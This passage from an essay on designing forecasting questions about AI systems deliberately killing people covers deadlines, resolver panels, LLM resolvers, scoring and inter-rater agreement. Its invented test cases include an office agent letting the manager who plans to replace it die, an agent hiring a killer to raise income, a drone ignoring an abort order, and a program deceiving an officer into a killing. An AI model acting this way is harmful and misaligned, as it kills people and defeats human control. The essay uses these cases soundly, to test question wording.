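Suppose a question covers three years, a killing is equally likely at any point in them, and proof always takes 18 months to appear. With a single deadline for both the killing and the proof, only killings in the first 18 months can count, so half are missed. Setting the evidence deadline 18 months after the event deadline lets killings from all three years count. Some investigations take longer, so two years seems a sensible minimum gap. The yearly summaries add further delay, because an incident that California reviews in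 February 2027 may not appear in one until January 2028.

The writer shouldn't rely on an official timetable either. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that large institutions almost never carry out an announced plan within the next three months. If a safety board promises its findings for the spring, an evidence deadline in June is too early.

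A later deadline also gives people time to correct mistakes. In March 2025 Kalshi, a US prediction market, had a question about how many people would watch the Oscars. Under its rules, the question would resolve when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published one within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kalshi kept the first figure, and traders who had bet on the correct one lost. The first stories about a machine that "decided to kill" are at least as likely to be wrong. Question writers can guard against this by requiring 90 days to pass after the evidence appears before the question resolves yes.

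Waiting for evidence ties up traders' money, and Sempere (2023) warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Both are reasons to keep the event period short rather than cut the time for evidence.

The criteria should specify whether the system's act or the victim's death must occur before the event deadline, because a poisoning victim may live for weeks. They should also require the death to occur after the question opens, so that a new interpretation of an old case doesn't resolve the question.

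### Who decides

The question's author knows best what the question was for, and on Manifold the author normally decides how it resolves. That works well for a small question that closes next month, but after five years the author may have lost interest or bet heavily on one side.

Platform staff, who resolve questions on Metaculus and Kalshi, are more dependable but have little time. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to resolve an ordinary question carefully with AI help, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. The average roughly fits the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows, but that is too little time to work out why an agent closed an alert.

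Polymarket instead lets holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit currency to the winners, so voters try to side with the majority. The true answer is usually the obvious one to converge on, but it is less obvious when the rules depend on somebody's purpose, as a dispute in January 2026 showed.

On 3 January, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The US said it would "run the country", but later walked that back. Polymarket had a question about whether the US would invade, and its rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket resolved the question as "no" because the US didn't seem to be trying to take territory. Many traders thought bombing a country and seizing its president was plainly an invasion.

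The argument was more about the operation's purpose than about what the soldiers had done, and some of the best evidence was a statement that the US had retracted. A question that requires an AI system to have "intended" a death is likely to cause the same kind of argument unless its criteria state which observations count as proof of intent. Astral Codex Ten attributes most such disputes to honest disagreement over ambiguous rules and doubts that any rules can cover every case, so someone will still have to use judgment.

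That is the main argument for an expert panel. In 2019 Parallel set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered to settle questions that no public source could answer. Some of these questions were about what an experiment would have shown if somebody had run it, which is close to what a resolver needs to know about an AI system's reasons. Parallel planned for a larger group from which it could draw the judges for each verdict at random. The council promises on its request form to reply within a week on whether it can take a question. But its first members signed up for about a year, so a question writer would have to make sure that a panel will still exist when the question closes.

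*AI safety forecasting questions* uses a similar idea in its question wording. Many of its items resolve to a "resolution council's" best estimate, including one on how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models, which, according to the list, China probably won't reveal directly. The list also notes that a council asked about the risk of an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A panel that has to judge a killing from newspaper stories has the same weakness. A panel is worth using only if it can see evidence that forecasters couldn't, or has time to study the evidence properly. It should have an odd number of members, with no stake in the outcome or in the company concerned, and it should publish its reasons.

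### Letting language models resolve it

Language models can already resolve ordinary questions fairly well. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. When their answers differed, as happened on 131 questions, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

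The expert checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and the agents had failed to annul two questions that needed it. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%, and that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. With only 100 answers checked, the true rates could easily be half or twice as high.

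These questions were about topics such as drug approvals, bond yields and hurricanes, where someone usually publishes the answer. The agents' weaknesses would matter much more for a hidden killing. They had trouble with long PDFs and with databases that require a search form. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source, and on their own they would not have annulled any questions. Both kinds of agent also found it hard to establish that an obscure event had not happened, because a lack of search results proves little. The same problem would arise in nearly every year without a proven AI-originated killing.

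A model may also have to judge a killing by another copy of itself or by a competitor's product. For now it seems best to have models search the databases and court filings for deaths that might count, which is tedious work they do cheaply, and to have people decide which ones do.

### Resolving to a probability

A panel that is 70% sure doesn't have to choose between yes and no. It can resolve the question to 70%, as Manifold already allows. On a market, a yes share then pays 0.70 units. For a forecaster with a Brier score, let *p* be her forecast and *q* the panel's probability. Her score is

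*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is the average of the scores she would get for a yes and a no, weighted by the panel's probability. If the panel settles on 70%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.22, and one of 20% scores 0.46. The best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.21, so an honest forecaster should enter the probability she expects the panel to reach.

Having a panel report a probability keeps information that a yes or no would discard. Suppose ten unrelated deaths each have a 5% chance of having been AI-originated. None comes close to any sensible standard of proof, so a yes-or-no question resolves no. But the panel can report the chance that at least one was AI-originated, which is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

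The drawback is that the result then depends on how the panel judges cases it can't prove. Two panels might reasonably assign 1% and 5% to each of the same ten deaths, and the question would resolve to about 10% with the first panel and 40% with the second. Readers may also be surprised to see a question resolve to 40% when nobody can name a victim. A yes-or-no question with a stated standard of proof is probably better for the general public, while a probability suits researchers who want an estimate of what happened.

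### From a 20% risk to a 5.8% forecast

All these choices enter into the number that a forecaster should give. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI-originated killing will happen before the event deadline. If it does, she gives it a 60% chance of becoming public before the evidence deadline. She then thinks there is a 50% chance that the proof will be adequate, and an 80% chance that the resolver will accept adequate proof. The probability of a correct yes is

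0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.048

or 4.8%. She also allows 1 percentage point for a false yes, in which the resolver mistakes something else for an AI-originated killing. Her forecast on the question should be 5.8%, although she believes the risk is 20%. If she enters 20% anyway, it worsens her expected Brier score by (0.20 − 0.058)², or about 0.02.

A stricter standard of proof lowers both the chance of a correct yes and the chance of a false one. The invented figures below illustrate this, with all other assumptions unchanged.

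| Standard | Chance that the proof is adequate | Correct yes | False yes | Right forecast | Share of yes answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 95% |
| Middle | 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 83% |
| Loose | 80% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% | 56% |

Moving from the middle standard to the loose one more than doubles the forecast, but only 2.9 of the extra 7.9 points come from real killings. The forecast also becomes less sensitive to the risk. If the forecaster's estimate of the risk doubles from 20% to 40%, her forecast rises from 5.8% to 10.6% under the middle standard, an increase of 83%, and from 13.7% to 21.4% under the loose one, an increase of 56%. The strict standard does better on both counts, but it misses about nine in ten real killings.

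Allowing more time for evidence is a better way to get more correct answers. If two extra years raise the chance of a killing becoming public from 60% to 85%, and false yes answers still add 1 percentage point, the chance of a correct yes rises to 6.8% and the forecast rises to 7.8%.

A reader can also roughly estimate the risk of a killing from a published forecast. In the middle case, a killing has a 24% chance (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80) of producing a correct yes. Subtracting the 1 point for false answers from the 5.8% forecast and dividing by 0.24 gives the original 20% risk. If the reader thinks the chance of a correct yes could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the same forecast is compatible with a risk of about 10% to 48%.

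## Writing the question and trying it on fourteen cases

No single question can cover both the killings that AI systems originate and the killings that humans assign to machines, so the drafts below use three. Question A covers killings that commercial AI systems originate, question B covers those that military AI systems originate, and question C covers killings by weapons that choose their own targets on a mission from a human.

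Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is a good model for question A. It is about whether an AI system will scam someone out of at least $500 before 2030 without explicit instructions to do so, and nine traders put the chance at 60%. The scam has to be "the AI's idea", which is close to the second test. Somebody must also establish the system's apparent intent, roughly as they would for a human scammer, from its chain of thought or an unambiguous pattern of behaviour. An AI that is merely confused or gives bad advice doesn't count. A question about killing can keep this structure but needs more detail, partly because the victim can't describe what happened.

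### Question A: commercial systems

> **Will a commercial AI system be shown to have caused a person's death on purpose before 2030, with no human asking for it?** This question is meant to forecast killings that AI systems originate outside military operations. It resolves yes if the evidence shows that (1) the system acted to cause the death, as its goal or as a means to its goal, and its action caused the death, (2) no human asked for the death or authorised it, and (3) the system was not a military system. A human asked for the death if most people, given the information the system had, would have understood an instruction as a wish for someone to die, or as permission to kill or seriously injure someone. A goal is not a request for a death just because a killing would achieve it, and an instruction from an AI system is not a human request. Side effects and malfunctions don't count, even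 if the system foresaw the death. Neither do killings by a system that a human gave a killer's role, or that its developers deliberately trained to kill people like the victim.

Condition 1 excludes fatal accidents, which would otherwise account for nearly all of the forecast. It also requires the action to have caused the death, so an agent that cancels an ambulance for a man who is already dead doesn't resolve the question.

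Condition 2 excludes murders in which a person uses an agent as a weapon. The scam question has a looser rule, under which strong prompting rules out a yes only if it directly implies illegal conduct. It gives "Go make me $1k as soon as possible, WHATEVER IT TAKES!" as an example of allowed prompting. This rule works for fraud, but the same words from a gang leader may well be permission to kill.

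Condition 3 doesn't require the system to be commercial in the ordinary sense. If it did, a killing by a police robot, or by the software that runs an army's payroll in peacetime, would belong to neither A nor B. The headline is therefore slightly narrower than the criteria, but "non-military" would make most readers think of the wrong machines.

### Question B: military systems

> **Will a military AI system be shown to have caused a person's death on purpose before 2030, without any human asking for it?**
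>
> This question is meant to forecast killings that AI systems decide on themselves in military operations. It resolves yes if the evidence shows that:
>
> 1. The system was a military system.
> 2. It acted in order to cause the death, as its goal or as a means to its goal, and its action caused the death.
> 3. No human ordered, requested or authorised the death. An order covers a death if the victim fits the order's description of the target or the system believed that the victim did. An order stops counting once a human has withdrawn it and the withdrawal has reached the software that decides whether to attack, in time to stop the attack. Approval doesn't count if the system got it by deceiving the person who gave it.
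>
> Deaths that result from misidentification or faults, or that are side effects, don't count.

Condition 3 does the most to determine which cases count. Its second sentence keeps cases of mistaken identity from resolving the question. The rule about withdrawn orders allows a drone's disobedience to resolve it. That rule refers to the software that decides whether to attack, since a radio may log a message that never reaches that software. The last sentence covers cases like the one in which a targeting program tricked an officer into killing the program's engineer.

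### Question C: weapons that choose their targets

**Will a weapon be shown to have chosen and killed a person before 2030, on a mission from a human but without a human approving that target?** This question is meant to forecast how far people let machines choose whom to kill. It resolves yes if the evidence shows three things. First, a human gave the weapon a task whose intended outcome was someone's death, and the order was still in force. A withdrawn order stays in force until the withdrawal reaches the software that decides whether to attack, in time to stop the attack. Second, the weapon's software selected as its target the person, or a vehicle, ship or building with the person in or on it, and began the attack. This counts even if the software mistook the person for someone else. Third, no human approved the target. Approving an area, a group or a kind of target is not approving a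 target, and neither is watching an attack without stopping it. A shot that a fault causes doesn't count if the software had selected no target, nor does the death of a bystander in an attack on another target.

Parallel gives an example of the mistake that condition 2 prevents. A question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve yes if the United States nationalised Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, because Ford had a self-driving research division. Many new weapons also use some machine learning, so a question about deaths from "AI weapons" could resolve yes when a pilot picks a target and fires. Condition 2 requires the software to have picked the target in the attack that killed the person.

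No case could meet condition 3 without its second sentence, because every commander approves something before launch. The second sentence also means that a missile that picks one ship out of a formation can resolve the question. A writer interested only in weapons that search for longer could add a minimum time between launch and attack.

Question C leaves out the first test because many weapons recognise objects and have no information about the people inside. Its answer may depend less on what weapons do than on whether an army or a reporter reveals it, a weakness that no definition can remove. Parallel describes a similar problem with a question about when a program will play *Angry Birds* better than any human, whose answer turned out to depend on whether anyone with enough money tried.

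### The rules that all three questions share

> *AI system.* A system counts if a model trained by machine learning chose the action that led to the death or, in question C, the target. *Military system.* An AI system is military if armed forces or an armed group use it in an operation where they have authorised lethal force, whoever built the model. *Acting to bring about a death.* This includes blocking a rescue, hastening the death of someone who would soon have died anyway, and getting a human (including the victim) to cause the death through persuasion, payment or deception. It also includes putting or keeping someone in a state such as being trapped or unconscious, as a means to the system's goal, if the system knew this state would almost certainly kill the person. *Dates.* The person must die between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029. The evidence must be public by December 31,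 2031. *Sources.* Two independent sources must support the finding, and at least one must have directly examined logs, orders or witnesses. Neither has to use this question's wording. *Resolver.* A panel of five people with no stake in the outcome decides by majority and publishes its reasons. It waits at least 90 days after the evidence appears before resolving the question yes. *Proof.* The panel must be at least 75% confident that one particular death meets the conditions. It decides whether the system was military on the balance of the evidence, and treats an even balance as not military. *Missing records.* Missing or secret logs prove nothing by themselves. If whoever held them destroyed them after the death or refused an independent review, the panel disregards that party's account. *Tests.* Only a real person's death counts. A killing during a test counts unless the testers told the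 system to kill or gave it a killer's role. It doesn't matter whether the system believed it was in a test. *Fallback.* If the wording clearly covers a case, the panel follows it, even if the result seems odd. If the wording is unclear, the panel chooses the reading that best fits the stated purpose. If no death has met the conditions by the evidence deadline, the question resolves no. If the panel no longer exists, the platform's administrators take its place.

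A writer should paste these rules into each of the three questions rather than put them in one and link to it from the other two. Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist* advises against making one question depend on another, because forecasters then skip the details. The checklist accepts some redundancy because rereading the criteria may reveal ambiguities.

The definition of an AI system settles what counts as one, which traders do ask about. On the Manifold market about an AI model killing a US resident, someone asked whether "AI model" included facial recognition and whether an attack by a military drone would count. The page shows no reply. The rule about hastening a death also comes from that market. Without that rule, if a hospital agent killed a patient to free his bed, the death might not count because he had only a week to live.

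The sources rule doesn't require anyone to announce that an AI meant to kill. Metaculus warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as when a losing candidate will concede, because people under pressure choose vaguer words. Few companies would write that their agent had killed a man on purpose, but a company might publish a timeline, the prompts and the results of some reruns, from which the panel can draw its own conclusion. The opposite mistake is to put off deciding what evidence will count. The Manifold market on the gap between a hundred "agentic" deaths and a far larger catastrophe starts counting from the hundredth death that people have "identified and agreed upon", with "list and method TBD".

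One particular death must meet the standard, so the panel can't add up weak suspicions about many deaths. The rule about tests excludes simulations but still allows a real killing in a laboratory to count. Under a similar rule in the scam question, an accident inside an AI company can count if it affects a real person and didn't come from safety testing.

The fallback rule is there because no writer can anticipate every case. *Systematizing epistemics* distinguishes between writing the details into a question at the start and stating principles, with a procedure for settling the details when needed. The drafts do some of each. Gil describes a 2016 bet on when a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and the parties had to find an arbiter. It is better to appoint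 the arbiter before anyone knows which side a dispute will favour.

The order of the fallback rule's first two sentences also matters. If purpose came first, a panel could override plain wording whenever it disliked the result, and forecasters would have to predict the panel's preferences. The rule's weakness is that readers may disagree about whether the wording is clear.

All this makes for a lot of fine print. Metaculus recommends putting the "gory details" in the fine print so that the question itself stays short, and it tells writers in its checklist to remove any complication that doesn't make a question more insightful. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a Kalshi market on which many traders lost real money as an example of how hard it is to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline. The commenter also thinks many people would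 stop writing questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. That is a good reason to accept less precision in a question about next week's weather, but an extra page of criteria is justified for a rare event that people will argue about for years.

### Fourteen invented cases

Careful checking doesn't catch every flaw in a question. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents rate 14,073 draft questions. They kept only those with the top mark for clarity, applied other filters and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. Human forecasters still rejected 12 of a sample of 149 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A more direct check is to invent deaths, including awkward cases, and check how the question would resolve for each.

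| Case | A | B | C | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack drone on a mission to kill enemy soldiers picks one out and kills him. | No | No | Yes | The army assigned the task, and nobody approved this target. |
| 2. The drone takes a farmer for a soldier and kills him. | No | No | Yes | It still chose the target, though wrongly. |
| 3. The drone kills a soldier after its commander has sent an abort order. | No | Disputed | Disputed | The answer depends on whether the order reached the targeting software in time. |
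| 4. A soldier fires a remote gun at a man, and AI aims it. | No | No | No | A human chose the target and fired. |
| 5. An officer approves a target that AI proposed, after looking at it for five seconds. | No | No | Disputed | The draft doesn't define approval. |
| 6. A fault makes a gun swing round and kill its own crew. | No | No | No | The software had not selected the crew as a target. |
| 7. A driverless car hits a pedestrian. | No | No | No | The death played no part in why the car acted. |
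| 8. A driverless car swerves into one person to spare five. | No | No | No | It would have swerved even if the lane had been empty. |
| 9. A man dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. | No | No | No | Nothing shows that the chatbot acted in order to bring about his death. |
| 10. A chatbot persuades a user to kill his father. | Disputed | No | No | The case doesn't include the chatbot's reason. |
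| 11. An office agent cancels an emergency call so that the manager who plans to replace it dies. | Yes | No | No | The death was its means of staying in place, and nobody asked for it. |
| 12. An agent poisons a woman because its user told it to. | No | No | No | The user asked for the death. |
| 13. An agent with the job of raising a landlord's income pays a man to kill a tenant. | Yes | No | No | Higher income is a harmless goal, and the hired man didn't originate the killing. |
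| 14. An office agent cancels an emergency call in a simulation. | No | No | No | Nobody died. |

Some of the undisputed verdicts will still annoy people. In case 12 an AI system plans and carries out a murder, but the murder doesn't count under any of the three questions. This follows from their purposes, since the case is evidence of what people will do with obedient agents rather than of the agents' own goals. Anyone worried about such murders needs a fourth question, which could reuse condition 1 of question A and reverse condition 2.

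Case 2 could also be controversial. The Manifold market on the first lethal strike by generative AI excludes at least some unintended targeting, and a reader might expect question C to do the same. But the army let the drone choose in both cases 1 and 2. If question C counted only correct choices, its probability would fall as the weapons became less accurate.

### The three disputed verdicts

In case 3, if the abort order reached the targeting software in time and the drone attacked anyway, the death counts under question B. If the abort order never got there, the original order was still in force and the death counts under question C. So if nothing else went wrong, one of the two questions should resolve yes. But if the log is lost and the panel thinks each version is 50% likely, neither reaches the 75% threshold, and both questions resolve no unless another death qualifies.

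An added rule could easily send such cases to question C, but the current result is probably right. Disobedience and a jammed radio mean very different things, and a panel that can't tell which one occurred has learned little about either.

The chatbot in case 10 is difficult because the table doesn't say whether it aimed at the death. Manifold's market on a US resident would resolve yes, because it counts any case in which a model convinces someone to kill another person. Question A also requires the chatbot to have aimed at the death rather than just agreed with the user, so on the facts in the table the answer is no. It would become yes if the logs showed, for example, that the chatbot raised the idea, came back to it whenever the user changed the subject, and told him different lies as he found reasons not to do it.

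Case 5 shows that condition 3 of question C is badly worded, because it allows two readings. An officer pressed a button marked "approve", so one reader will conclude that a human approved the target. Another will reply that nobody can assess a target in five seconds and that the machine really made the choice. The stated purpose arguably favours the second reading.

One remedy is a minimum time, for instance 60 seconds. Armies rarely publish how long officers look at each target, though, and an officer who has watched a building all day may need only a moment. The better remedy is to define approval by something that investigators can usually find out. The revised condition reads:

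> No human approved the target. A human approved it if someone who was free to refuse chose to let the weapon attack this particular target, however quickly and on however little information. Approving an area, a group or a kind of target does not count, and neither does watching an attack without stopping it.

Case 5 is now a clear no. The drawback is that an army could have one officer approve 400 targets an hour and question C would never resolve yes, so readers may underestimate how much the army has delegated. A separate question about how long officers spend on each target would measure that better than arguing over the word "approve".

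### Measuring agreement between two readers

Other people should judge the cases, because the writer who invented them will find their own wording clear. McHugh, writing about medical data, notes that researchers can easily agree on whether a patient survived sepsis but find it much harder to agree on the redness around a wound. In a question about AI killings, it is easier to agree on whether someone died than on why the system acted.

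As an invented example, suppose two readers get the original drafts and don't discuss them. For each case, they say whether it would resolve at least one of the three questions yes. Both answer yes to cases 1, 2, 11 and 13, and no to cases 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 14. Only the first reader answers yes to the abort order and the persuasive chatbot, and only the second answers yes to the five-second approval.

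| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reader: yes** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **First reader: no** | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | 5 | 9 | 14 |

They agree on 11 of 14 cases, or 79%. This sounds better than it is, because two people who answered at random would also agree quite often. The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced a measure called kappa to correct for this. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, the formula is

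κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get Pₑ, multiply the two readers' shares of yes answers, do the same for their no answers, and add the results.

1. Observed agreement: Pₒ = 11/14 = 0.786
2. Chance of two yes answers: 6/14 × 5/14 = 0.153
3. Chance of two no answers: 8/14 × 9/14 = 0.367
4. Chance agreement: Pₑ = 0.153 + 0.367 = 0.520
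5. Kappa: κ = (0.786 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.55

A kappa of 0 means that the readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. These two readers scored 0.55, so their agreement exceeded chance by 55% of the largest possible margin. No cut-off for a good kappa is generally accepted, but 0.55 is uncomfortably low for wording that will decide who gets paid.

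If both readers answer no to case 5 under the revised condition, they agree on 12 of 14 cases, with the first reader still answering yes to six and the second now answering yes to four. Chance agreement is 0.531, and kappa rises from 0.55 to 0.70. With only 14 cases, a rough 95% interval around the original kappa runs from about 0.1 to 1, so the improvement could easily be luck. The revision was also tested on a case it was written to fix, so a fair trial needs new cases and preferably new readers.

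The readers should also differ from each other. Two of Bosse and colleagues' three Gemini agents had identical prompts. Those two disagreed with each other on 70 of the 1,499 questions, and each disagreed with the third agent on about 100. If each agent answered yes about 29% of the time, which was the share of yes among the final answers, kappa was roughly 0.89 for the matching pair and 0.84 for the pairs that included the third agent. Two colleagues who have spent months discussing AI misalignment may similarly agree because they share assumptions, which would make their agreement weak evidence that a stranger would read the question the same way.

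Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose two readers sort 1,000 real deaths, nearly all of them obvious accidents. Both answer yes to one death, each answers yes to two others that the other reader rejects, and both reject the remaining 995. They agree on 99.6% of the deaths, but kappa is only 0.33, because two readers who almost always answer no would agree on almost every death by chance. Kappa is the more useful figure here because the readers agreed on only one of the five deaths that either of them flagged.

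### Checking the forecasts against each other

Forecasts on related questions have to fit together, and a forecaster can check this years before any of the questions resolves. Suppose someone writes down these invented figures:

| Question | Forecast | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A: commercial system | 4% | None |
| A, counting only deaths in which the system blocked a rescue | 5% | Higher than A |
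| B: military system | 3% | None |
| Any AI-originated killing | 9% | Higher than A and B added together |
| C: weapon that chose its target | 60% | None |

A narrower question can't be more likely to resolve as yes than a broader one that contains it. Any killing that resolves the rescue version as yes also resolves question A as yes, so the rescue version's probability can be at most 4%. The same applies to dates, since a killing before 2029 is also a killing before 2030.

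If these forecasts were market prices, anyone could make money from the mistake without risking a loss. A trader would sell a share in the narrow question for 0.05 and buy one in question A for 0.04, which leaves her 0.01 ahead. If a system kills by blocking a rescue, she owes 1 on the first share and collects 1 on the second. If a commercial system kills in some other way, she owes nothing and collects 1.

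In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how serious an inconsistency is. They count a check as failed if the profit in a simple model market reaches 0.01, which is about what a trader could make if the forecasts for two opposite outcomes added up to 110%. The 5% and 4% above would give a profit of only about 0.0006, so a forecaster who rounded carelessly needn't worry. If she had given the narrow question 20%, the profit would be about 0.07, and she would probably have misread one of the questions.

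Questions A and B together set limits on "any AI-originated killing":

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

With A at 4% and B at 3%, the chance that at least one resolves yes has to be between 4% and 7%, so 9% is impossible. To find the exact figure, she has to estimate the chance that both do. If she thinks B has a 25% chance of resolving yes when A does, the chance of both is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1%, and the chance of at least one is 4% + 3% − 1% = 6%. If A and B were independent, it would be 6.9%. They probably aren't, because a tendency to kill in one kind of system would make the same tendency more likely in the other.

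The check doesn't show which forecast to change. She may have reached 9% because she was thinking of police robots and hadn't noticed that question A covers them. If so, her forecast for A should go up. Her 60% for question C is compatible with any figures for A and B, because the aim to kill in question C is a human's.

These limits hold only if the criteria fit inside one another. If question A required 75% confidence and the broad question required 90%, a killing could resolve A yes and the broad question no. If the panel also had to be 75% confident that a system was military or that it wasn't, a drone equally likely to belong to an army or a smuggler could resolve the broad question yes without resolving either A or B yes. The shared rules avoid this by deciding that one point, whether the system was military, on the balance of the evidence.

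Forecasts can also be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who gives 1% to A, 1% to B and 2% to either passes these checks, even if the real risk is ten times as high. Paleka and colleagues found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores, but that adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them consistent didn't improve its accuracy. An inconsistency is therefore more useful as a reason to rethink the forecasts than as an error to correct by arithmetic.

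Some of the most informative checks in their experiments involved conditional probabilities, with correlations above 0.9 between consistency and accuracy. Question A allows a check of this kind. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an independent evaluator will report by the end of 2028 that a public model often blocks simulated rescues. She gives question A an 11% chance if that happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast for A should then be

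0.30 × 0.11 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.04

which matches the 4% in the table. If she had instead given 25% and 5%, A would have to be 11%, and she would need to decide whether she had exaggerated the importance of the report or underestimated the risk all along.
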